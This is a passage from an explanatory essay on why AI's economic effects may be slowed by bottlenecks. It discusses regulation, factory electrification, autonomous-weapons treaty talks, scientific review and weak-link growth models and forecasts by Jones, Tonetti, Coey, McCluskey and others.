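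Other delays protect no one, as when an application sits unread for months or two agencies ask for the same study one after the other. A delay is more likely to be worthwhile if somebody uses it to learn something. The software company Epic sold hospitals a program that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. A trial in a few hospitals would have delayed the program but might have revealed the fault.

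People can agree about all the costs and still disagree about whether to wait. Suppose a medical program would save 100 lives a year if it works, but would cost 300 lives before anybody noticed if it is faulty. A reliable test takes a year. If q is the chance that the program is faulty, testing first saves more lives when

300q > 100(1 − q)

which means when q is above 25 percent. A developer who thinks the chance is 5 percent will see the test as a deadly delay, and a doctor who thinks it is 40 percent will see it as protection. The people at risk may also be different from those who benefit, and then even an agreed value of q doesn't settle the matter.

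Liability can slow the adoption of a technology after regulators have approved it. A doctor who follows a wrong diagnosis from an AI may lose a lawsuit or a medical licence, so doctors have good reason to check its answers. If a diagnosis used to take 15 minutes and checking the AI's answer takes 10, the doctor works at most 1.5 times as fast, however quickly the AI answers. Legislators could make the AI's developer liable instead. That would save time, but patients could be harmed by mistakes that a doctor would have caught.

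### Four stages with different speeds

The best-known argument that such delays will dominate is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. By "normal" they don't mean unimportant. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades. Their argument divides the process into four stages:

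- Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models.
- Product development turns a method into something people can use, such as a program that helps them write code.
- Early adoption is when individuals start using the product and learn what it is good for.
- Adaptation is when organisations, laws and habits change to make full use of it.

A breakthrough can quickly speed up invention without doing much for the other three. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned within hours to play chess better than any human by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because a car's mistakes on a public road can kill people. Many organisations also depend on knowledge that nobody has written down, so developers may have to repeat this learning process in each industry or even each company.

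In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many limits on AI lie outside the AI system, so the system can't remove them by improving its own design. Air traffic control still uses mid-20th-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising are obvious. The system is hard to replace because it has to keep running during the replacement.

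### The factory and the electric motor

Narayanan and Kapoor take their main historical example from the economic historian Paul David, whose *Computer and Dynamo* compared computers with electric generators. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but electricity had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years.

A 19th-century factory typically had one large steam engine, which turned a long overhead shaft. Belts ran from the shaft to the machines, so owners packed the machines close to the shaft, often on several floors. When owners first bought an electric motor, many put it where the steam engine had been, kept the shafts and belts, and gained little.

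The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own small motor. Owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, usually in a single-story building, and could stop one machine without stopping the rest. But they had to work out the new layouts by trial and error, and to hire and train workers differently. Many also had old factories that still worked, and it made little financial sense to tear them down. In 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, and the share did not pass half until about 1919.

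In a later paper, *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution*, David responded to economists who doubted that electricity and computers had much in common. He gave further evidence that both technologies needed many additional inventions before they raised productivity.

### Could AI reorganise the workplace itself?

More than a billion people already use AI, and they didn't need a new power station or factory to start. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that access to a product is different from changing how one works. A survey in August 2024 found that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but their use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours. The estimated productivity gain was 0.125 to 0.875 percent, which implies a gain of about 25 percent per hour of use. If people had used AI for 40 percent of their working hours with the same benefit per hour, productivity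 would have risen by only about 10 percent.

Those figures are more than two years old, and AI has become much more capable since. An agent that finishes a day's work by itself could make an hour of use many times more productive. So the survey is good evidence that AI can have many users and still have a small effect, but poor evidence of how large the effect is now.

A stronger reply is that AI, unlike an electric motor, may do the reorganising itself. An AI system can study how an office works, propose a better arrangement, write the software for it and teach the staff to use it. A new company could also organise itself around AI from the beginning, as new factories did with electric motors, and take customers from companies that change slowly.

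This reply works better for some delays than for others. Factory owners in 1900 were free to rearrange their machines, but they mostly lacked the knowledge to do it and didn't want to throw away working buildings. AI could probably shorten that kind of delay a great deal, especially in offices, which have fewer expensive machines to replace. It would help less with SunZia, where knowing the best route didn't give the developer the right to use it.

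*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of the essay, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. Electricity also took decades to spread, but it couldn't invent its own successors. Narayanan and Kapoor admit in a footnote to their guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that it is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself repeatedly.

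### Thirteen years to agree to write rules

Governments have spent even longer discussing weapons that can choose and attack targets without human control. In 2013 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers, decided to hold talks on autonomous weapons. On November 21, 2026, they agreed to start working out rules, which they hope to finish by 2028. They left open whether the rules would be legally binding.

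The UN disarmament office's *Timeline of LAWS in the CCW* lists only 62 days of meetings between 2017 and 2023 for the main group of experts on lethal autonomous weapons. The group agreed on ten guiding principles in 2018 and one more in 2019. In 2021 it met for 20 days and adopted no substantive report. UNA-UK, a British group that supports the UN, wrote at the time that a few countries, including the UK, the US, India and Russia, had used the consensus rule to block progress.

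Any one of the convention's 128 members can block a decision, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the US, Russia and Israel opposed them. Under such a rule, the most reluctant country is the bottleneck, and persuading the other 127 faster would not speed up a decision.

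*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed during the last night. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so he isn't neutral, but his account is unusually detailed. The majority began the week proposing to negotiate a binding protocol. By Friday afternoon this had become a "framework protocol", and after midnight an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about 2 a.m. the text still promised to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions. Russia reportedly objected, and by 3:30 the text promised only to "elaborate" an instrument and no longer included the prohibitions.

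Russia's delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind, so any wording it could accept had to promise less than "negotiate" did. An AI could have suggested hundreds of alternatives within seconds, but that would have helped only if the countries had wanted the same thing and lacked the words for it.

Countries can agree on a treaty faster without the reluctant ones. In 1996 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed only to restrict landmines, not to ban them. That October, Canada invited willing countries to negotiate a ban separately, and 122 of them signed it 14 months later. But the US, Russia and China never joined, and since 2025 several of Russia's neighbours have withdrawn. Countries could agree on an autonomous weapons treaty just as quickly if they left out those most likely to build the weapons, but the treaty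 would not bind the countries left out.

Slow agreement delays a technology only where the law forbids it until the necessary people consent. SunZia's developer, for example, couldn't build until everyone with a veto had agreed. Elsewhere, slow agreement delays the safeguards instead, as in the weapons talks, where armies can build autonomous weapons until everyone agrees to stop them.

### Could AI slow science down?

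Scientists need few permits to publish a paper, but other scientists still have to read it and decide whether to believe it. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Could AI slow science?* (2025), argue that AI may make this harder by producing papers faster than people can judge them. They compare the increased output to adding lanes to a road when a toll booth is causing the traffic jam.

The number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015. Yet by several measures, major discoveries have not become more frequent. These measures are crude, and one based on citations doesn't count AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, as a breakthrough. But if progress has stayed roughly steady despite the growth in papers, more papers alone probably won't speed it up.

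More papers could even slow scientific progress. Suppose the scientists in a field can carefully read 1,000 papers a year. If 2,000 are published, 100 of them important, and the scientists choose at random, they will read about 50 important papers. If AI raises the total to 6,000, with 150 important ones, they will read only about 25.

Errors in the use of machine learning make the problem worse. Narayanan and Kapoor report that such errors, mostly from before generative AI, had affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields. They also worry that AI will solve problems without helping anyone understand the solutions. The mathematician William Thurston once proved so many theorems about foliations, a way of dividing a space into layers, that other mathematicians left the subject. Plenty of interesting questions remained, but few people understood his results well enough to continue.

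Later evidence supports part of this argument. *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi et al., 2025) found that scientists who appeared to use AI for writing posted about a third more papers in one large online archive and over 50 percent more in two others. Polished writing used to be a sign of a better paper, but this was no longer true of papers that AI had probably helped write. In October 2025 the main archive for computer science stopped accepting review articles that had not already passed peer review, because its volunteers couldn't keep up. Many researchers in the survey by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT had growing backlogs of untested hypotheses.

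Scientists may also study less varied topics. Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, examined 41 million papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but the range of topics in AI-assisted research was about 5 percent narrower. The comparison can't establish how much AI contributed to these differences, since ambitious scientists may be quicker to adopt it. Most of the papers also came before today's language models.

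Other evidence points the opposite way. Kusumegi and colleagues found that people who searched with an AI tool came across newer and less-cited work than people who used an ordinary search engine, which should help new ideas get noticed. In mathematics, computers can check a proof as quickly as AI can write it, as they did with the Navier–Stokes result, so even many wrong proofs need not waste anyone's time. A reader of *Could AI slow science?* objected that it describes the language models of July 2025, while people who predict rapid progress have far more capable systems in mind.

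Such systems might help with the judging too. In the example with 6,000 papers, a filter that made readers four times as likely to pick an important paper would raise the number they found from 25 to 100, twice as many as before AI. In a mildly encouraging early experiment at a large AI conference in 2025, organisers gave randomly chosen reviewers automatic suggestions for making their reviews clearer and more specific, and 27 percent of those who received suggestions revised their reviews. But the experiment didn't test whether the conference then accepted better papers. Researchers could test that by asking an AI to judge papers that others confirmed or refuted after its training data ended. In slow fields, such as medicine, they might have to wait years for enough of these results.

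## What bottlenecks imply for the speed of progress

Economists have a simple model of what happens to total output when some tasks, such as writing software, speed up enormously and others, such as drug trials, hardly change. One version implies that AI will add only one or two percent to American incomes by 2040. Critics of that version expect the economy to be growing by 30 percent a year by then. The forecasts differ mostly because they use different values for a few numbers that nobody has measured well.

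### Weak links

A weak link is a task that an economy needs and cannot easily replace with more of another task. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones notes that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, yet nobody has become 100 million times more productive. Someone still has to decide what the computer should calculate. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) adds that American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1870, and that neither electricity nor the internet changed that rate for long.

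How much weak links matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily people can replace one task with another. If the elasticity is one half and a task becomes 10 percent cheaper compared with the others, people use only about 5 percent more of it, so they spend a smaller share of their money on it.

With an elasticity of one half, the formula for an economy with two kinds of task is simple. If people do an amount X of one kind and Z of the other, and a and b show how important each kind is, total output Y satisfies

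1/Y = a/X + b/Z

If AI makes the first kind free, people can have as much of it as they like, and a/X shrinks to zero. If those tasks used to take a share s of all spending, then a/X was also a share s of the right-hand side, so output rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − s)

This is also the maximum speed-up under Amdahl's law, with shares of spending in place of shares of time. For any other elasticity σ below 1, output is multiplied by this factor raised to the power σ/(1 − σ). The table shows how many times larger output becomes.

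| Share of spending that becomes free | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (roughly the share of software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

The large gains come late. Suppose the elasticity is one half and AI makes another 2 percent of the original tasks free each year. After ten years, output is only a quarter higher, and an observer could easily conclude that AI was a disappointment. Output doubles only after 25 years, when half of the tasks are free. The next doubling needs only another quarter of the tasks and takes 12.5 years, and the one after that takes about six.

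Bottlenecks that delay the benefits of AI need not delay its harms in the same way. If AI makes software free, output rises by 2 percent, but if an attacker disables 90 percent of software, output falls by 15 percent. (The software term in the formula becomes ten times as large, which raises the total from 1 to 1.18, and output is the inverse of that total.) For this reason, Jones warns that weak links may slow the benefits of AI and speed up its risks.

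The table leaves out an important benefit because it treats the people who used to do the free tasks as idle. If they could all move at once to the remaining tasks and do them equally well, output at an elasticity of one half would quadruple when half of the tasks became free and grow a hundredfold at 90 percent. Real workers need training, so the true gain would be somewhere between the table's figures and these.

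Output can also grow enormously despite a permanent weak link. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that checking AI's work will be the last weak link, and that even if AI does 99 percent of the work, the remaining human oversight will prevent unlimited growth. But at an elasticity of one half, making 99 percent of tasks free still multiplies output by 100.

The best evidence for a low elasticity comes from computers. The share of American business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3 percent, even though a chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If people could easily replace other things with computing, that share would have risen as computing got cheaper. But these figures end before most of the recent boom in AI data centres, so the share may have risen since.

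### How fast machines have taken over tasks

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, used the weak-link model to estimate how much past automation had contributed to growth. No statistics existed on the share of tasks machines did in each decade, so they asked Deep Research, OpenAI's AI research tool, to list 100 to 150 essential tasks in each industry and judge how far machines had taken over each one. By this estimate, machines did 33 percent of tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. In an average year, machines took over about 1.7 percent of the tasks that people still did.

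Jones and Tonetti also assume that the tasks machines take over next use, on average, at least as much labour as the other tasks people still do. They base this on Moravec's paradox, the tendency for things that are hard for people to be easy for machines, and vice versa. AI has so far fitted the pattern, since it can prove theorems that defeated mathematicians while Tesla still struggles to build robot hands that last. If the assumption is wrong, machines may have contributed less to past growth than the model suggests, and people's own improvement may have contributed more.

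Productivity growth in private business, which excludes the effect of having more workers and machines, averaged 1.2 percent a year between 1950 and 2023. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. Machines and other capital received about 35 percent of income, so this difference contributed about 0.35 × 3.6 = 1.3 points of growth, more than the 1.2-point total. If machines had improved but taken over no new tasks after 1950, at least 87 percent of the growth would have disappeared.

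These results depend heavily on the AI tool's estimates. If machines took over tasks only half as fast as it estimated, the 3.6 points would shrink to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic" and plan to repeat it many times to see how much the answers vary.

### A slow future and a fast one

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop to their model. Higher output funds more research, research produces better machines, and better machines take over more tasks, which raises output again. They run the model under two scenarios. In the slow one, machines keep improving at the rate seen across private business since 1950. In the fast one, all machines improve as quickly as those in the computer industry, where machines have improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people.

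Their projections have changed, as they warned they might. An early version projected that incomes would be 4 percent above their usual trend by 2040. The growth rates in Jones's May 2026 slides imply a gain of only one or two percent by 2040 in the slow case, and about 15 percent by 2075. In the fast case, the same slides show the economy growing by 13 percent a year in 2040, with incomes at 3.2 times their usual trend.

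The projected date of a growth explosion has moved much further. Balsinde (2026) reported in *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of a talk in February, that explosive growth would take about 75 years to arrive. The slow case still implies a date after 2100, if an explosion comes at all. The March version added the fast case, in which incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so the date marks when the model stops being realistic. The May figures for the fast case are higher, which implies an even earlier date.

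The fast case starts in 2020 with growth of 4.7 percent a year. American growth since then has averaged much closer to the usual 2 percent, so the dates in the fast case should probably be several years later.

Long-run growth depends on whether machines eventually do every task. If they do, growth explodes, but if 3 percent of tasks always need people, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people improve at those tasks. In the slow case, though, these two futures look almost the same for the next 75 years, so we couldn't tell from economic statistics over the next few decades which one to expect.

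### More intelligence with the same hands

*(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, a Brookings Institution working paper by the neuroscientist Kording and the economist Marinescu (2025), divides the economy into intelligence tasks and physical tasks, based on whether somebody has to be physically present. Writing a report counts as an intelligence task because a person can do it remotely. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical, although they take a lot of thought. The two kinds of work depend on each other. A better recipe helps a cook only up to a point, because somebody still has to prepare the food.

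They combine the two kinds of work as the weak-link model does. Suppose each accounts for half of spending, the elasticity of substitution between them is one half, and physical capacity stays fixed. Ten times as much intelligence then multiplies output by 1.82, a hundred times as much multiplies it by 1.98, and no amount more than doubles it.

Kording and Marinescu think physical capacity will lag because its costs fall much more slowly than AI's. The price of having AI do a given task halves about every six months. The average industrial robot cost more than $100,000 in 1995 and about $20,000 in 2025, so its price halved about every 13 years.

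The model also implies that AI pushes workers into physical jobs. With the main settings, wages rise at first and then fall as AI takes over the remaining intelligence tasks. But if the amount of AI doubles every six months, wages keep rising until AI does all of those tasks, and level off some time later.

Some of their evidence that intelligence has limited returns is weak. They cite a finding that the top 3 percent of earners score slightly lower on cognitive tests than people who earn a little less. But people differ far less from one another than they would from an AI that runs in millions of copies, so we can infer little from this finding about what such an AI could do. Their evidence from earlier computers is more relevant. Information technology became much cheaper and more powerful, yet even in the 1990s and 2000s it added at most about one percentage point a year to growth.

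The argument depends most on how fast physical capacity can grow. Once intelligence is abundant, output in this model can grow only as fast as physical capacity does. Capital in the American economy has been growing by about 3 percent a year. If robots could build robots and factories fast enough to double physical capacity every year, as in an industrial explosion, the limit on output would also double every year. Someone could therefore accept the model and still expect extremely fast growth.

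### Why the two camps talk past each other

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) argues that Jones and Tonetti's work is a reasonable account of past automation but is unlikely to change the minds of people who expect rapid growth. Coey writes that "there is nothing particularly 'AI' about the model", since a growth economist would have recognised its parts ten years ago. He suggests five changes.

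The model assumes that new ideas improve machines at every task by the same proportion. In reality, companies have a strong reason to direct research at whatever is holding everyone up, because that is where they can earn the most. Jones agrees that weak links earn high returns. How much this helps depends on the bottleneck. A shortage of robot gears attracts new gear factories, but a trial of an osteoporosis drug has to wait to see how many patients break bones, and more spending doesn't make those fractures happen sooner. The disagreement is about how much extra research speeds up the hardest tasks, which probably varies a great deal from task to task.

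The model also can't represent AI that improves AI, because it doesn't distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas. This feedback loop could be very fast, but AI research has bottlenecks of its own. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) shows that if the share of research tasks that only people can do shrinks too slowly, those tasks set the pace. It also finds that AI has to get cheaper to run as well as more capable, because a fixed number of AI systems doing research can't sustain exponential growth. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), Davidson and colleagues found that growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. The most important factor here is how quickly the human share of research shrinks.

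Third, Coey argues that AI may change how research works. Jones and Tonetti assume that each time the stock of ideas doubles, it takes eight times as much research to keep ideas growing at the same rate. AI could reduce this increase by helping scientists find and combine earlier work.

A small change could matter a lot in the very long run. Jones and Tonetti calculate a number, Φ (phi), that measures how strongly growth feeds on itself. If Φ is below 1, growth eventually settles at

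Φn / (1 − Φ)

where n is population growth. In the slow case Φ is 0.95 and n is 1 percent, so growth would very gradually approach 19 percent a year. If Φ is above 1, growth explodes. Suppose AI meant that each doubling of ideas required four times as much research instead of eight. Φ would then rise to about 1.4. But Jones and Tonetti also give a rough formula for the time until the explosion, and starting from growth of 2 percent it gives nearly 120 years. This change could therefore decide whether growth ever explodes while making little difference to a forecast for 2040.

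Coey also suggests treating AI agents as a new kind of worker whose numbers grow with investment, which would remove the shortage of people for any task an agent can do. But Jones and Tonetti estimate that remote-style cognitive work accounts for about a third of the economy. At their March elasticity of 0.3, making all of it free would raise output by only 19 percent, not counting gains from new ideas or from workers moving to other jobs. AI agents would have to do much more than today's office work to produce explosive growth by themselves.

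Finally, he suggests that AI might help people with bottleneck tasks instead of replacing them. Jones and Tonetti assume that people improve at their tasks by 0.5 percent a year, a figure they chose by introspection. If some tasks always need people, long-run growth falls to that rate, and incomes take about 140 years to double. If AI helped nurses and electricians improve by 3 percent a year, incomes would double in about 24 years. The assumed rate of human improvement could therefore matter more than almost anything else if people remain essential.

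Coey admits that it is much easier to suggest such changes than to build a model that includes them. Until somebody builds one, we can't tell how large their combined effect would be.

### Removing the human links

Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, expects the economy to be growing at least 30 percent a year by 2040. He thinks nearly all of his disagreement with Jones is about when robots will be able to do general work as well as a typical person. McCluskey expects this around the end of this decade, and he reads Jones's slow case as implying the 2040s or later.

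Jones and Tonetti list jobs they think people will keep doing for decades, such as rewiring an old building or helping a person with dementia through a confused night. McCluskey expects AI to be more productive than people by about 2030 at any of those jobs that economic growth depends on. He accepts that people may keep doing a few of the others, perhaps including dementia care. He argues that Jones's data, some of which end in 2017, stop too early to show what changed when AI began to apply what it had learned on one task to others.

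A low elasticity of substitution makes any scarce input a bottleneck. McCluskey therefore goes too far when he argues that the elasticity, which he gives as 0.2 in Jones's work, stops mattering once people are no longer the weak links. He himself expects energy limits to slow growth after 2030. But robots and factories can multiply much faster than people, so replacing a shortage of workers with a shortage of equipment could still raise growth enormously.

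McCluskey's date for capable robots is the weakest part of his argument. He assumes the rapid growth in the length of tasks AI can complete will extend to physical work, but METR found much slower improvement in self-driving than in software. Even if the robots worked well by 2030, there would not be many of them. Denain and Rivière think the world could clearly make up to 3 million humanoids a year by then if demand surged. Starting from about that many robots, it would take ten yearly doublings to match the human workforce of roughly 3 billion. McCluskey's forecast for 2040 is therefore possible only if robots both become capable and multiply very quickly, though fewer would be needed if they worked day and night.

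Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu had reached a more cautious conclusion in their 2023 review, *Explosive growth from AI automation*. They asked whether AI could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now. Their main argument that it could is that companies could make more AI workers, but not more people. Doubling the number of workers and machines would roughly double output, and new ideas from the extra workers would raise it further. That would leave even more to invest in additional workers and machines.

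"Explosive Growth from AI Automation: A Review of the Arguments" examines nine counterarguments, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and judges that most are unlikely to be decisive. It concludes that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence isn't warranted. Regulation, physical bottlenecks and the pace of automation are especially uncertain.

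The weak-link formula shows why the pace of automation matters even when people still do some tasks. At an elasticity of one half, making 90 percent of tasks free multiplies output by ten. The economy grows by about 26 percent a year if that happens over ten years, but by less than 5 percent a year if it takes 50, even though the same bottlenecks remain at the end.

### What the forecasts assume

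Economists who use similar methods can get very different answers for the next decade too. Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66 percent in total over ten years, and by less than 0.53 percent once he allowed for tasks that are hard for AI to learn. According to Jones and Tonetti, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his data choices and calculated a gain of 0.7 percentage points every year, about ten times as much.

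Other forecasts seem to conflict mainly because they start from different assumptions or predict different things:

| Forecast | What it assumes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, slow case | Machines improve as they have since 1950 | Incomes 1–2% above trend by 2040 |
| Jones and Tonetti, fast case | All machines improve as fast as computers have | Growth of 13% a year by 2040 |
| McCluskey | General-purpose robots arrive around 2030 | Growth of at least 30% a year by 2040 |
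| Amodei | AI already surpasses Nobel Prize winners in most fields | 50–100 years of biology in 5–10 years |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | The milestone comes this century | AI beats top professionals in all mainly non-physical jobs by about 2050 |

Amodei's forecast implies that biology would advance five to 20 times faster once very capable AI exists. For a tenfold speed-up, biologists would have to shorten or avoid at least nine tenths of the time that research now takes, including the waiting, and bottlenecks could prevent that.

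*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel for a different milestone, AI that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that this happens by 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Because the milestone covers every such occupation, a single one could delay it by years after AI had mastered the rest. It also leaves out most nurses, builders and laboratory technicians, so the panel's dates don't show when AI will be able to do physical work.

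The two forecasts can therefore both be right. The century of biological progress Amodei predicts could be finished by 2040 if the AI he describes arrived in 2030, or by 2060 if it arrived in 2050. That 20-year difference would come entirely from when the AI arrived, so it wouldn't be evidence about how long experiments take.

Economic growth is also an incomplete measure of progress. Conversable Economist suggests that people alive today might gain several decades of healthy life from AI-based research, and that such benefits could matter more than the effect on output. A cheap cure for a common cancer would add little to total output compared with its value to patients. Medical progress could be rapid even while economic growth is slow.

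### Can a record of underestimating AI help?

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public were the furthest off. AI experts came closer but still expected too little progress, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but models reached 94 percent by September.

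This is good evidence that forecasters should expect AI to become capable sooner than they used to think, and that people should take early dates more seriously, including those for the Forecasting Research Institute's milestone. It is weaker evidence about what happens afterwards. A computer can check answers to mathematics problems in seconds, so a forecaster who is far too pessimistic about FrontierMath can still be right about how long a drug trial takes.

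Revenue is a better guide to practical use, since customers pay only if they expect to benefit. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they reached $100 billion by July. But customers can subscribe to an AI model without building anything or getting a permit, and the combined revenue is still less than 0.1 percent of the world's output.

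The choice of forecasts also favours fast-moving subjects. Within 18 months, someone can score a prediction about a benchmark, but not a prediction that a new alloy will need ten years of testing. Any early record of forecasts will therefore contain mostly predictions about things that could change quickly.

By contrast, older forecasts have sometimes overestimated practical change. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. Jones points out that there are now more radiologists than before and that they earn more. He explains that they do much more than read scans, so AI can take over part of the job and make the rest more valuable. His other example is self-driving cars. In 2005 several driverless vehicles completed a desert race organised by DARPA, an American military research agency, but more than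 20 years later most cars still need a driver. Jones chose these two well-known cases to illustrate weak links, so they don't show how often people overestimate practical change.

A fairer test would score dated forecasts about physical and social change separately from forecasts about AI benchmarks. Several can be checked soon. Elon Musk expects Tesla to produce Optimus robots on a large scale around the end of 2027, governments hope to finish rules for autonomous weapons by 2028, and Insilico Medicine hopes for the first results of its final rentosertib trial by December 2029. If most such goals are met early, people who expect bottlenecks to last should change their minds. If these dates slip while AI keeps beating benchmark forecasts, that will greatly strengthen the case for long delays.
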